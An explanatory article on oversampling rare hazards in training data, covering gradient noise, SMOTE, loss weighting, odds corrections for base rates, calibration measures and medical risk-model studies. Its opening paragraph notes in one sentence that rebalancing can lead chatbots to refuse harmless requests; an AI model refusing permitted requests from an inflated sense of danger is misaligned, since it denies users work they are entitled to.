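# Oversampling Rare Dangers in Training Data and Its Effect on a Model's Base Rates

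## Why developers add extra examples of rare dangers

Oversampling rare dangers means training a machine-learning model on a higher share of dangerous cases than it will encounter in use. Developers do this with medical risk models, driving systems, fraud detectors and chatbots that have to turn down harmful requests, because a model learns little about a hazard that appears only once in a million training examples. *Rebalancing* is the wider term for any change to the training mix, or to how heavily training counts each error, that gives rare cases more influence than their natural share. It can make the model overestimate how common danger is, and then raise too many alarms, brake unnecessarily or refuse harmless requests.

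Suppose that 1 in every 1,000 scenes in front of a car contains a hazard, such as a person lying in the road. A program that always answers "safe" is right in 99.9% of scenes but misses every hazard. The 1-in-1,000 rate is about right for real driving. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the driverless-car company Waymo, describes an automatic search for unusual and demanding situations in 6,391,012 miles of driving logs. The search picked out 6,888 miles, or 0.1%, and human reviewers then rejected about 70% of those.

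Accuracy misleads in the same way on medical images. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known mammography dataset. A decision tree, a model that sorts cases through yes-or-no questions, reached about 97% accuracy on it, but labeling every case normal scored 97.68%.

### Why rarity slows learning

A neural network learns in small steps. Each step uses the gradient of the error on a batch of examples to adjust the network's parameters and reduce that error. If 1 in 1,000 scenes contains a hazard, about 77% of batches of 256 scenes contain none. If one in a million does, a hazard appears roughly once every 3,900 batches.

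Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, gave the problem its name and a theorem. Write ρ for the share of rare events in the data, and compare two ways of estimating the gradient. One averages the contributions of all cases. The other keeps the contributions of the rare events and sets everything else to zero. If the ordinary cases cancel out on average, both estimates aim at the same value, but their noise differs:

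$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{all cases}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{rare cases only})$$

When rare cases are 1 in 1,000 examples, the noise, measured as variance, is at least a thousand times larger than it would be with the rare cases alone. If a rare case's contribution is typically about as large as any other case's, rare cases make up only a share ρ of the total squared size of the contributions. Dropping the other cases therefore removes nearly all the noise, but none of the signal, because their contributions cancel out.

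Both assumptions are strong, and Liu and Feng say that they serve mainly to keep the proof clean. In ordinary training, they rarely hold at the same time. Contributions are most nearly equal in size at the start, when the parameters are random, but the model still has much to learn from common cases then, so their contributions do not cancel out. The factor 1/ρ is better read as an idealised limit than as a forecast for a particular model. The theorem also does not justify training on crashes alone. In an earlier version of the argument, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) noted that the rare set has to include near misses in which the car avoided a crash, since otherwise the gradient reflects penalties without rewards.

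Experiments show that a model can take longer to learn a rare category. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and cut one category from 5,000 images to 50, or about 1 in 900 of the total. ResNet-18, a common image network, got almost none of those 50 right for about 60 passes through the data. They also measured how much longer the rare category took to reach 90% accuracy than the collection as a whole. For ResNet-18, the extra time was 292% with 50 images, 164% with 500, and zero with 4,000. The largest network they tried still needed 145% more time with 50 images.

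Those accuracies are for the training images, so they overstate how well a network learns the rare class late in training. Ismail (2026), in *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, found that networks eventually fit the rare class, but largely by memorising it, and that what they learn this way fails on new cases, so training for longer looks like a poor remedy.

The length of the delay depends partly on the optimiser, the rule that turns a gradient into a step. *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues, 2026) derives upper bounds on how long training can go without improving on a rare group. If the group's influence on the training error becomes ten times weaker, the bound grows about a hundredfold for plain gradient descent, but only about tenfold for simplified versions of AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models,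 and of the newer Muon. In a small language model trained on Wikipedia text, the error on the rarest 5% of tokens (words and word fragments) rose throughout under plain gradient descent, while under AdamW and Muon it spiked and then fell. Upper bounds do not show which optimiser will do better on a given problem, and Bachoc and colleagues had seen a comparable relative delay in preliminary runs with AdamW, so modern optimisers probably shorten the delay without removing it.

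### Ways to rebalance

The oldest fix is to repeat the rare cases (*oversampling*), discard common ones (*undersampling*), or do both. *SMOTE* (Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues, 2011; first appeared in 2002) describes a typical example from the 1990s. Researchers who wanted to spot oil slicks in radar images had 42 slicks and 2,471 harmless look-alikes. They drew 100 of each, repeating slicks as needed, and trained a decision tree on the even mix. The tree missed 14% of the slicks and wrongly flagged 4% of the look-alikes.

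Each half of this has a cost. Discarding common cases throws away information about what safe looks like. Repeating rare ones adds no information, and Chawla and colleagues showed that a decision tree responds by drawing ever tighter boxes around the few cases it has, which is overfitting. Their alternative, SMOTE, creates new rare cases by interpolation:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + \lambda\,(x_j - x_i), \qquad \lambda \text{ random between 0 and 1}$$

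Here $x_i$ is a real rare case and $x_j$ is one of its nearest rare neighbours (the original paper used five), so the artificial case lies somewhere on the line between them. On mammography data with 260 abnormal and 10,923 normal examples, repeating the abnormal examples many times produced much larger decision trees than SMOTE did, and those trees recognised the abnormal class less well. The rule suits tables of numbers but not photographs, because averaging two street scenes pixel by pixel produces a double exposure.

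A developer can also *weight the loss*, the quantity that training tries to reduce, without changing the data. Counting each error on a rare case ten times has, on average, the same effect on the gradient as including the case ten times. In the simplified network that *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) analyses, weighting changes how fast the model learns rare classes relative to common ones. These relative speeds depend on the ratio between the weights, so multiplying every weight by the same constant does not change them.

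Some training methods select hard examples rather than rare ones. *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system* (2019) describes a driving network that learned only from the examples with the largest errors in each batch. The network behaved more safely in rare events but performed somewhat worse in common driving scenes.

The remaining option is to find or make more dangerous cases. Xu and colleagues collected 4,021 driving segments using the kind of search described above. Tesla's "shadow mode", which Liu and Feng mention, looks for moments when the human driver and the software disagree. Simulators can generate dangerous scenes. New cases add information that repeated ones cannot, provided they are realistic. Driving systems badly need new cases because, according to Liu and Feng, the imbalance in safety-critical perception is often more than a million to one, while standard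 rebalancing methods usually handle less than a thousand to one.

### Alarms, probabilities and how to measure them

One table can illustrate most of the vocabulary, using an example of 100,000 scenes in which 1 in 1,000 contains the hazard. The detector in this example catches 90% of hazards and wrongly flags 1% of safe scenes.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 90 | 10 | 100 |
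| Safe | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The *base rate* is how often the hazard occurs in the population where the model will work, here 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. The *natural distribution* is the full mix of cases in that population. *Sensitivity*, or recall, is the share of hazards that set off an alarm, here 90%. The *false positive rate* is the share of safe scenes that set one off, here 1%. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are real, here 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%. The detector's accuracy is 98.99%, lower than the 99.9% of the program that always answers "safe".

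Precision depends heavily on the base rate, as the formula that Intharah and colleagues give makes plain:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate} + \text{false positive rate} \times (1 - \text{base rate})}$$

On a test set that is half hazards, the same detector would have a precision of about 99%. The oil-slick classifier is also less precise on the original images, where its error rates would produce about 36 real alarms and 99 false ones from 42 slicks and 2,471 look-alikes.

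Most detectors produce a score, often meant as a probability, and the system acts when the score passes a *threshold*. Lowering the threshold catches more hazards but also raises more false alarms. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, explain how to choose a threshold, using a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Performing extensive surgery on every woman whose estimated risk is above 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. A surgeon can defend that choice only if about 10% of women with an estimated risk of 10% do have a malignant tumour.

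A model has good *calibration* if its probabilities match how often the cases turn out positive, so that about one in ten of the cases it rates at 10% are positive. *Discrimination* is how well the model ranks dangerous cases above safe ones. Dividing all of a calibrated model's probabilities by 100 would leave the ranking unchanged but make the probabilities far too low.

The usual measure of discrimination is the *area under the ROC curve*, or AUROC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on how the cases are ranked, so it doesn't show whether the base rate is wrong.

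The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 for danger, 0 for none), and lower is better. It reflects both discrimination and calibration, and its scale depends on the base rate. A model that predicts the base rate $p$ for every case scores $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for an even mix and about 0.001 for a hazard that appears in 1 of 1,000 scenes. A very low score on rare events therefore may not mean that the model can tell dangerous cases from safe ones.

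*Expected calibration error* sorts the cases into groups by predicted probability and averages the gap between prediction and outcome, weighting each group by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{observed frequency}_m - \text{mean prediction}_m\bigr|$$

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, call expected calibration error the most widely used measure of miscalibration, and note that nobody can estimate it with guaranteed accuracy without making assumptions about the data. It can also be small even when a model greatly overstates a rare danger. Suppose the detector in the table assigned an average hazard probability of 50% to the 1,089 scenes it flagged, of which 8% were hazards, and was perfectly calibrated on all the others. Its alarms would overstate the danger sixfold, but with those scenes in one group, the expected calibration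 error would be below 0.005 because they are only about 1% of the total.

Medical statisticians prefer two numbers that show the direction of the error. Both come from fitting a line to the model's own predictions on the log-odds scale, where a probability $p$ becomes $\ln(p/(1-p))$:

$$\text{log-odds of the outcome} = a + b \times \text{predicted log-odds}$$

The *calibration slope* is $b$. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme (too close to 0 or 1), and a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. The *calibration intercept* is the value of $a$ when $b$ is fixed at 1. It is negative when the probabilities are too high on average and positive when they are too low. Van Calster and colleagues tested the ovarian model on 894 women and found a good AUROC (0.91) and a good slope (0.93), but an intercept of 0.81. The model ranked tumours well and the spread of its probabilities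 was about right, but there were 23% more cancers than it predicted.

Rebalancing can produce the opposite error, making probabilities too high even when the model still ranks cases well. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, trained two types of model on five public datasets. Discarding common cases until the classes were equal in size raised the average expected calibration error from 0.052 to 0.186, partly because so little data remained, while the AUROC, which measures ranking, fell only from 0.850 to 0.839. With SMOTE, the calibration error rose only to 0.061 and the AUROC improved slightly.

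A driving system needs to handle rare cases well and estimate accurately how rare they are, but there is a trade-off between the two. Liu and Feng wrote in 2022 that a car drives over-cautiously if it overestimates the chance of dangerous behaviour by others, and fails unexpectedly if it underestimates that chance.

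## How changing the mix changes the predicted probabilities

A developer can often calculate in advance how far rebalancing will distort a model's probabilities. Bayes' rule is enough if the new mix changes only how common dangerous examples are.

### The shift in the odds

The arithmetic is simplest in odds. An event with probability $p$ has odds of $p/(1-p)$, so a probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. Write π for the base rate and $x$ for everything the model can observe about a case, such as a camera image. Bayes' rule gives the odds of danger as

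$$\frac{P(\text{danger}\mid x)}{P(\text{safe}\mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{P(x\mid\text{danger})}{P(x\mid\text{safe})}$$

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how often $x$ occurs among dangerous cases with how often it occurs among safe ones. For an alarm from the detector in the earlier table, it is 90% divided by 1%, or 90. On the road, the odds of a hazard start at 1 to 999, and an alarm raises them to 90 to 999, which matches the detector's precision of about 8%.

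Now suppose that a developer draws cases at random within each class, but in such numbers that a share π′ of the training set is dangerous. Hazards in this set look like hazards on the road, and safe scenes look like safe scenes on the road, so the likelihood ratio is the same. Only the starting odds differ. If the model learns the new mix perfectly, its score $s$ satisfies

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'}\times\frac{P(x\mid\text{danger})}{P(x\mid\text{safe})}$$

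Dividing one equation by the other removes the likelihood ratio:

$$\text{true odds} = \frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi'/(1-\pi')}$$

In an even mix of dangerous and safe cases, an alarm from the detector means the odds of danger are 90 to 1, a probability of 98.9%. If only 1 in 1,000 cases is dangerous, dividing those odds by 999 gives the correct probability, about 8%.

Elkan (2001) proved an equivalent formula in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and noted that it is odd because it lets a classifier trained on one population give correct probabilities in another. Nearly all machine-learning research had assumed that the two populations had to match.

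Developers who undersample can use a shorter version. If they keep every dangerous case and a random fraction β of the common ones, the odds of danger in the training set rise by a factor of 1/β, and the correction is

$$p = \frac{\beta s}{\beta s + 1 - s}$$

*Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford, 2024) credits this form to Dal Pozzolo and colleagues (2015). The form doesn't include the base rate, so a developer who started from natural data only has to remember β.

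In *Recalibration after Negative Sampling*, Haupt tested this correction on 10,000 simulated cases, about 10% of them positive. One logistic regression was trained on all the cases and another on a subset of 2,026, half of them positive. After correction, the subset model's average prediction matched the base rate almost exactly, and its median prediction was 1.1%, against 1.0% for the full-data model. The two models differed more at high probabilities, where the 95th percentile was 76% for one and 85% for the other.

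### Translating scores and thresholds

If a hazard appears in 1 of 1,000 scenes in the world but in half of the training set, then π = 0.001, π′ = 0.5, and the correction factor is 1/999. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9, which become 9/999, so the true risk is about 0.9%. A score of 0.5 means a true risk of 0.1%, the base rate, so the scene is no more dangerous than average. The score has to reach 0.999 before a hazard is as likely as not.

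To translate a threshold, the developer runs the formula backwards. Suppose that a car should slow down when the true risk of a hazard is 1%, which is odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 999 gives odds of about 10.1, so the threshold on the rebalanced score has to be about 0.91. The answer depends strongly on the training mix:

| Hazards in the training set | True risk at a score of 0.5 | True risk at a score of 0.9 | Score at a true risk of 1% |
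|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (natural) | 50% | 90% | 0.01 |
| 1% | 9% | 47% | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.9% | 7.5% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.91 |

The right threshold on the true risk comes from the costs of the two errors. If correct decisions cost nothing, Elkan's rule is to act when

$$p \ge \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a false alarm} + \text{cost of a miss}}$$

Acting at a true risk of 1% therefore makes sense if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer who trains on an even mix and leaves the threshold at 0.5 is acting at a true risk of 0.1%, which makes sense only if a miss is 999 times as bad. That ratio follows from the training mix, and perhaps nobody considered whether it was right.

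Elkan also solved the problem in the other direction, for learning algorithms that always use a cutoff of 0.5. Multiplying the number of safe examples by $p^*/(1-p^*)$ makes that cutoff correspond to a true risk of $p^*$. For a 1% threshold, that means keeping 1 safe scene in 99, which leaves about ten safe scenes for each hazard, far more than in an even mix.

Elkan derived the rule but advised against relying on it. Changing the mix has little effect on how standard Bayesian classifiers and decision trees learn, so Elkan recommended training on the data as they are and using the predicted probabilities to make the decision. The mix does affect pruning, the step that cuts a decision tree back after it has grown. When dangerous examples are rare, C4.5, a common tree-building program, often prunes the tree to a single leaf that classifies everything as safe.

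### What stays the same

The correction multiplies all the odds by the same constant, so it doesn't change the ranking or the AUROC. It doesn't change the likelihood ratio either. With an even training mix, $s/(1-s)$ is the likelihood ratio, which is why Elkan considered an even mix reasonable when the developer doesn't yet know the base rate. Someone can multiply this ratio by the base-rate odds later, once they have an estimate from the place where the model will be used.

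This applies to a model that has learned both mixes perfectly. Real models learn from limited data, and discarding most of the safe cases can make them rank cases less accurately, as Liu found.

On the log-odds scale, the multiplication becomes a subtraction. Dividing the odds by 999 lowers every log-odds by ln 999, or about 6.9. Logistic regression models the log-odds directly, as a constant (the intercept) plus a weighted sum of the inputs:

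$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_k x_k$$

The shift is the same for every case, so it moves the intercept $\beta_0$ and leaves the other coefficients alone.

Epidemiologists have relied on this for decades. In a *case-control study*, they recruit people who have a disease and often an equal number who don't, because following a random sample of the population until enough people fell ill would take far too long. The coefficients show how much a factor such as smoking multiplies the odds of the disease. But the intercept is meaningless without the base rate, so researchers need that rate to estimate how likely a smoker is to have the disease.

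King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, urged political scientists to work the same way. They had 303,814 observations of pairs of countries, one for each pair and year since the Second World War, and only 1,042 of them were at war. Collecting better information on every pair would cost a fortune, and most of it would concern pairs such as Burkina Faso and St. Lucia. King and Zeng proposed keeping all the wars and a small random sample of the rest, which could save about 99% of the variable costs of data collection. The researcher then fits an ordinary logistic regression and corrects the intercept:

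$$\beta_0^{\text{corrected}} = \hat\beta_0 - \ln\left[\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\times\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'}\right]$$

For an even mix of war and peace, the amount to subtract is ln(302,772/1,042), or about 5.7. They added that researchers would seldom need more than two to five peaceful pairs for each war, because each additional pair adds less information than the last.

King and Zeng wrote that epidemiologists usually credit the correction to a 1979 paper by Prentice and Pyke, and econometricians to a 1977 paper by Manski and Lerman, who in turn credited an unpublished comment by Daniel McFadden. King and Zeng added a derivation that covers most other statistical models. In a neural network whose last step turns log-odds into a probability, the developer subtracts the same quantity from the constant in the output layer.

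King and Zeng's paper is also known for describing an error in the opposite direction. Even on natural data, logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of a rare event when it has few events to learn from. Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, explains that the problem is the small number of events rather than their rarity. At the same 2% rate, 20 events among 1,000 cases are a problem, but 2,000 among 100,000 are plenty. Undersampling does not fix this. In King and Zeng's simulations, the error in the intercept grew as they discarded more of the non-events, partly because the sample shrank. So even after a correct adjustment for the mix, a model trained on few events can still give probabilities that are somewhat too low.

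### When the formula fails

Elkan stressed that the formula relates true probabilities to each other, whatever method a developer uses to estimate them. Applying it to a model's scores also requires assuming that the cases within each class are still typical of that class and that the scores are accurate for the training mix. Common ways of rebalancing violate one or the other of these assumptions.

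**Selection by difficulty.** Developers prefer to keep safe cases that resemble dangerous ones, because a model learns more from them. Suppose a model can observe only whether an object is visible on the road, and this signal produces the alarms in the earlier table. The developer has 100 hazards and wants 100 safe scenes to go with them.

| | Hazards | All safe scenes | 100 random safe scenes | 100 hard safe scenes |
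|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object visible | 90 | 999 | 1 | 90 |
| No object | 10 | 98,901 | 99 | 10 |

With random safe scenes, the model gives scenes with a visible object a score of 90/91, which the formula correctly converts to 8.3%. With hard safe scenes, hazards and safe scenes are equally common with and without a visible object, so the model scores every scene 0.5 and no longer ranks those with an object as riskier. The formula converts all these scores to 0.1%, although the true risks are 8.3% with an object and 0.01% without one.

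The developer can reverse the damage if they recorded how the selection worked. *Local case-control sampling* (Fithian and Hastie, 2013) shows that the selection shifts the log-odds by an amount $b(x)$ that differs for each kind of case. Here the developer kept 90 of the 999 safe scenes with an object and 10 of the 98,901 without one. Using those two fractions as separate values of β restores both risks exactly.

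Fithian and Hastie developed a method for choosing a subsample and correcting for the selection. The developer fits a rough pilot model to estimate the probability of each outcome, then trains the final model mostly on cases whose actual outcome had a low estimated probability. Adding the pilot's log-odds to the final model's corrects for the selection. If logistic regression is the right kind of model and the pilot is good, the final estimates have exactly twice the variance they would have with all the data, even when the subsample is a tiny part of it.

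Researchers can also introduce selection bias without noticing. King and Zeng give the example of a study that takes its liver cancer patients from a local hospital and its healthy people from the whole country. Besides having cancer, the patients have sought care, found a specialist and taken the right tests. A model will pick up those differences, and no change to the intercept will remove them. The same could happen to a driving system trained on hazards from one city and safe scenes from another.

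*Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (Zadrozny, 2004) sorts these situations by what the selection depends on. If it depends only on the label, the correction formula applies. If it depends on both the label and the features, a model cannot learn the right relationship without more information about how the selection worked. If it depends only on the features, a model such as logistic regression needs no correction, given enough data. For example, doubling the number of night scenes, dangerous and safe alike, may well raise the share of hazards in the training set, but it doesn't change the risk in a given night scene, so applying the formula would introduce an error.

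SMOTE's synthetic cases are mixtures of real ones and vary less than the originals. Blagus and Lusa (2013), in *SMOTE for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data*, showed that when each case has many measurements, SMOTE keeps the average of each measurement but shrinks its variance to two thirds of the original. If the two real cases being mixed are independent and the mixing weight λ is uniform between 0 and 1, the variance is multiplied by the average of $(1-\lambda)^2+\lambda^2$, which is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3.

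Suppose that one such measurement follows a bell curve among real hazards and that nearly all the hazards in the training set are synthetic. A model that learns this set perfectly, and then gets the usual correction, will overestimate the odds by about 25% for a typical hazard but put them at less than half their true value for a hazard two standard deviations from the average. The error is largest for unusual hazards, which may be the ones the developer was most worried about.

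The distortion from SMOTE should fade as the number of real rare cases grows. *Theoretical Convergence of SMOTE-Generated Samples* (2026) proves that the synthetic distribution then approaches the real one, and *Do we need rebalancing strategies?* (2024) finds that with default settings the synthetic cases end up very close to the real ones. But people use SMOTE because they have few rare cases. On the datasets Liu tested, the correction that worked for undersampling did not work for SMOTE, and Liu concluded that developers have to recalibrate on real data instead.

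When a model is too simple to fit the truth, its best fit depends on the mix of training data. Fithian and Hastie illustrate this with an invented rare disease. Eating oatmeal raises the risk for the 10% of people with a family history of the disease and lowers it for everyone else, but the logistic regression can fit only one effect of oatmeal for everyone. On natural data, the fit concentrates on people with a family history, because only their risks are large enough to matter, and oatmeal appears to multiply the odds of disease by about 4. On an even mix of sick and healthy people, the other 90% count for much more, and oatmeal appears to multiply the odds by 0.44. Correcting the intercept doesn't fix this error, which is in the coefficient for oatmeal. For this reason, King and Zeng preferred to weight the data back to its natural proportions when a researcher doubts the form of the model.

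Duplicating hazards may never produce the expected shift in predicted probabilities if the network memorises its training examples. Repeating a hazard 999 times gives it more weight, which matters when training examples compete, for instance when a hazard and a safe scene look so alike that the model must give them nearly the same score. But a large network can often tell all its training examples apart and fit every label at once. Its error on each hazard is then so close to zero that it remains very small even when multiplied by 999.

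Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weighting changed a range of networks early in training, but that its effect shrank with further passes through the data as long as the network could separate the classes. Some of the effect returned with L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, and with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, but not with dropout, which switches off random parts of it. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) gave a theoretical explanation in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) later re-examined the effect and found that weighting made no visible difference to deep networks on an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, while a linear model on overlapping classes kept favouring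 the label with more weight.

A developer who assumes the full shift occurred can therefore overcorrect badly. If a network's prediction of 5% was already right, dividing its odds by 999 lowers it to 0.005%. With large networks, measuring the shift on natural data is safer than calculating it from the mix.

The formula carries over any errors the model made on its training mix and can make them much larger. If half the training scenes contain a hazard but only 1 in 1,000 real scenes does, a score of 0.99 means a true risk of 9%, and a score of 0.999 means 50%. An error of less than one percentage point in the score becomes an error of 41 points in the corrected probability.

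Phelps and colleagues measured this in simulations where they knew every true probability. In one set, the event had a base rate of about 2% and they kept about 2% of the common cases. The formula left no error for a perfect model. The corrected probabilities were off by an average of 0.75 percentage points when a model's scores were too close to 0.5, and by 2.4 points, more than the base rate, when the scores were too close to 0 or 1.

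### When a wrong base rate does harm

Some systems use only the order of the predicted probabilities. If a bank's investigators can check 100 payments a day, they take the 100 with the highest probabilities, and the list is the same whether those probabilities are 0.99 or 0.09. The bank therefore doesn't need to correct a wrong base rate.

The shift in predicted probabilities does harm once a decision depends on costs. In Elkan's example, a bank decides whether to approve a card payment of $x$ dollars. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of $x$, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. For a payment of $1,000, refusing is better when the probability of fraud is above about 3.8%.

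Suppose 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, but the model learned from equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate payments and gives this payment a score of 0.5. If the bank treats that score as the probability of fraud, it expects approval to lose $490 on average, so it refuses the payment. The true risk is 0.1%, so approving would have earned about $19 on average, while refusing loses about $20. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* derives general expressions for the extra cost of deciding on miscalibrated probabilities.

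A fixed threshold fails in the same way. If engineers program a car to brake whenever the risk exceeds 1%, but use a model trained on an even mix, the car will brake whenever the true risk exceeds about 1 in 99,000.

The scores also cause errors when another program treats them as probabilities. For example, a planner might add them up to forecast how many hazards a fleet will meet. In the example with the visible objects, a model trained on 100 hazards and 100 random safe scenes gives a score of 0.99 with an object and 0.09 without one. Over 100,000 scenes containing 100 hazards, those scores add up to a forecast of more than 10,000. Nearly all of the excess comes from scenes with no object, whose scores look low.

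A downstream model trained on the upstream model's scores for natural data can correct for the shift, because its own intercept adjusts. Its predicted probabilities will be wrong if someone later replaces the upstream model with one trained on a different mix, even if the new model ranks cases better.

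## Deciding whether to rebalance medical risk models

Medical risk models offer the clearest test of rebalancing because researchers can train the same model on the same patients with and without it, then score both versions on a separate, unrebalanced group of patients. Developers often have to decide whether to rebalance because most medical outcomes are uncommon. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026), a review of machine-learning models for surgery, counted 131 studies in which the rarer outcome made up less than 20% of cases, including 77 in which it made up less than 5%. More than half of the 131 made no correction. Forty-five studies rebalanced the training data, and 39 of those used oversampling.

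### Rebalancing a logistic regression

Later researchers built on an experiment in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022). Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues had records of 3,369 premenopausal women who had undergone surgery for a tumour in or near an ovary. About 20% of the tumours were malignant. The team used logistic regression to estimate the chance of malignancy from the woman's age, the size of the tumour and the number of papillary structures (small growths) in it. They trained one version of the model on the original records of 2,695 women, and three others after using undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE to make malignant and benign cases equally common. They tested every version on the other 674 women, then repeated the experiment with ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients.

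Rebalancing made almost no difference to the ranking, with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.80 for every version, but it made the probabilities much too high. The calibration intercept, ideally zero, was 0.06 for the ordinary logistic regression on the natural mix and between −1.32 and −1.50 for the rebalanced models.

The odds formula predicts this almost exactly. Of the 2,695 women in the training set, 518 (19.2%) had a malignant tumour. An even mix multiplies the odds of malignancy by 2,177/518, or 4.2, which should move the intercept by −ln 4.2, or −1.44. A woman with a true risk of 10% would then score about 32%, and one with a true risk of 20% would score 51%.

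A result from one dataset could be due to chance, so van den Goorbergh and colleagues also simulated patients. Their 24 scenarios varied the size of the training set (2,500 or 5,000), the number of predictors (3 to 24) and the share of patients with the outcome (30%, 10% or 1%). They generated 2,000 training sets for each scenario and tested the models on 100,000 further simulated patients. In every scenario, the median AUROC of models trained on rebalanced data was no higher than that of models trained on the natural mix.

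Undersampling often lowered it, especially when the outcome was rare. If 1% of 2,500 patients have the outcome, undersampling to an even mix leaves about 25 patients with it and 25 without. With 24 predictors, ordinary logistic regression could not produce a stable fit from so few patients.

Apart from that case, refitting the intercept on the original data brought it back to nearly zero. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues pointed out that rebalancing and then recalibrating is worth the effort only if it improves how well the model ranks patients, which it did not do in their study.

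### Other algorithms and real patients

Logistic regression is a simple model, and more flexible ones might need rebalancing. In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) tested six algorithms in 18 simulated scenarios, again with 2,000 datasets each. The six were logistic regression, a support vector machine (which separates the classes by the widest margin), a random forest (which averages many decision trees), XGBoost (which adds trees one at a time to correct the errors so far) and two methods with undersampling built in.

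Carriero and colleagues found that, on average, no algorithm was better calibrated after rebalancing than before. When 2% of patients had the outcome, the calibration intercepts centred on zero only for the four ordinary algorithms trained on unrebalanced data. The two methods with built-in undersampling overestimated risk even when trained on unrebalanced data.

Recalibration did not always correct the miscalibration. Carriero and colleagues adjusted only the intercept, which removes the average overestimate but leaves the slope unchanged. In the 2% scenario, XGBoost had a slope of 0.84 on the natural mix and 0.22 after SMOTE. At a slope of 0.22, when one patient's predicted odds are 7.4 times another's, the actual odds are only about 1.6 times as high. Methods that also adjust the slope can do better, and Liu's results, covered in a later section, suggest they usually do.

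Carriero and colleagues also used the records of 34,098 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital, 17% of whom died within 90 days of admission. They trained models on 976 patients and tested them on the rest. Every model trained on rebalanced data overestimated the risk of death, and a random forest trained on data that had not been rebalanced ranked patients best.

In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of real patients by retraining published risk models on ten datasets with 605,842 patients in total. They invited the original developers to take part and to change only the mix of the training data. The outcomes included diabetes, coronary disease and death in intensive care, with rates from 1.9% to 34.9%.

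The median change in AUROC was −0.002 with oversampling, −0.004 with undersampling and −0.01 with SMOTE. The undersampling result was compatible with no change. The Brier score worsened, rising by a median of 0.029 to 0.080 depending on the method, which is a large increase for rare outcomes. In a dataset where 4% of people had undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost's Brier score rose from 0.027 to 0.184 after undersampling. A model that gave everyone a 4% risk would have scored 0.038.

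The odds formula predicts many of the intercepts in these experiments, including some for models much more complex than logistic regression:

| Outcome and model | Source | Share with the outcome | Predicted intercept | Measured after rebalancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated outcome, logistic regression | van den Goorbergh and colleagues | 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |
| Simulated outcome, logistic regression | van den Goorbergh and colleagues | 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
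| Coronary disease, logistic regression | Andersen and colleagues | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.05 to −2.12 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | Andersen and colleagues | 13.9% | −1.82 | −1.47 to −1.83 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | Andersen and colleagues | 4.0% | −3.18 | −1.81 to −3.42 |

In the two diabetes rows, the values furthest from the prediction come from SMOTE, whose synthetic patients do not look quite like real ones.

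Of the ten datasets, the one on cardiovascular death is a poor test of rebalancing. Its logistic regression had an intercept of −3.30 before any rebalancing, about what equal class sizes would have produced, so the original training procedure probably already gave the rare class extra weight. Rebalancing could hardly make that model's probabilities worse, and its Brier score even improved slightly with oversampling and SMOTE.

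Random forests trained on duplicated patients are a partial exception to the general pattern. They often stayed well calibrated in Carriero and colleagues' simulations, but not on the intensive-care data. Carriero and colleagues did not explain why the forests stayed calibrated, but a likely reason is that large trees can place a patient and all their duplicates in a small group of their own, so the copies barely affect predictions for anyone else. Neural networks that memorise repeated hazards have the same problem, which makes the standard correction risky.

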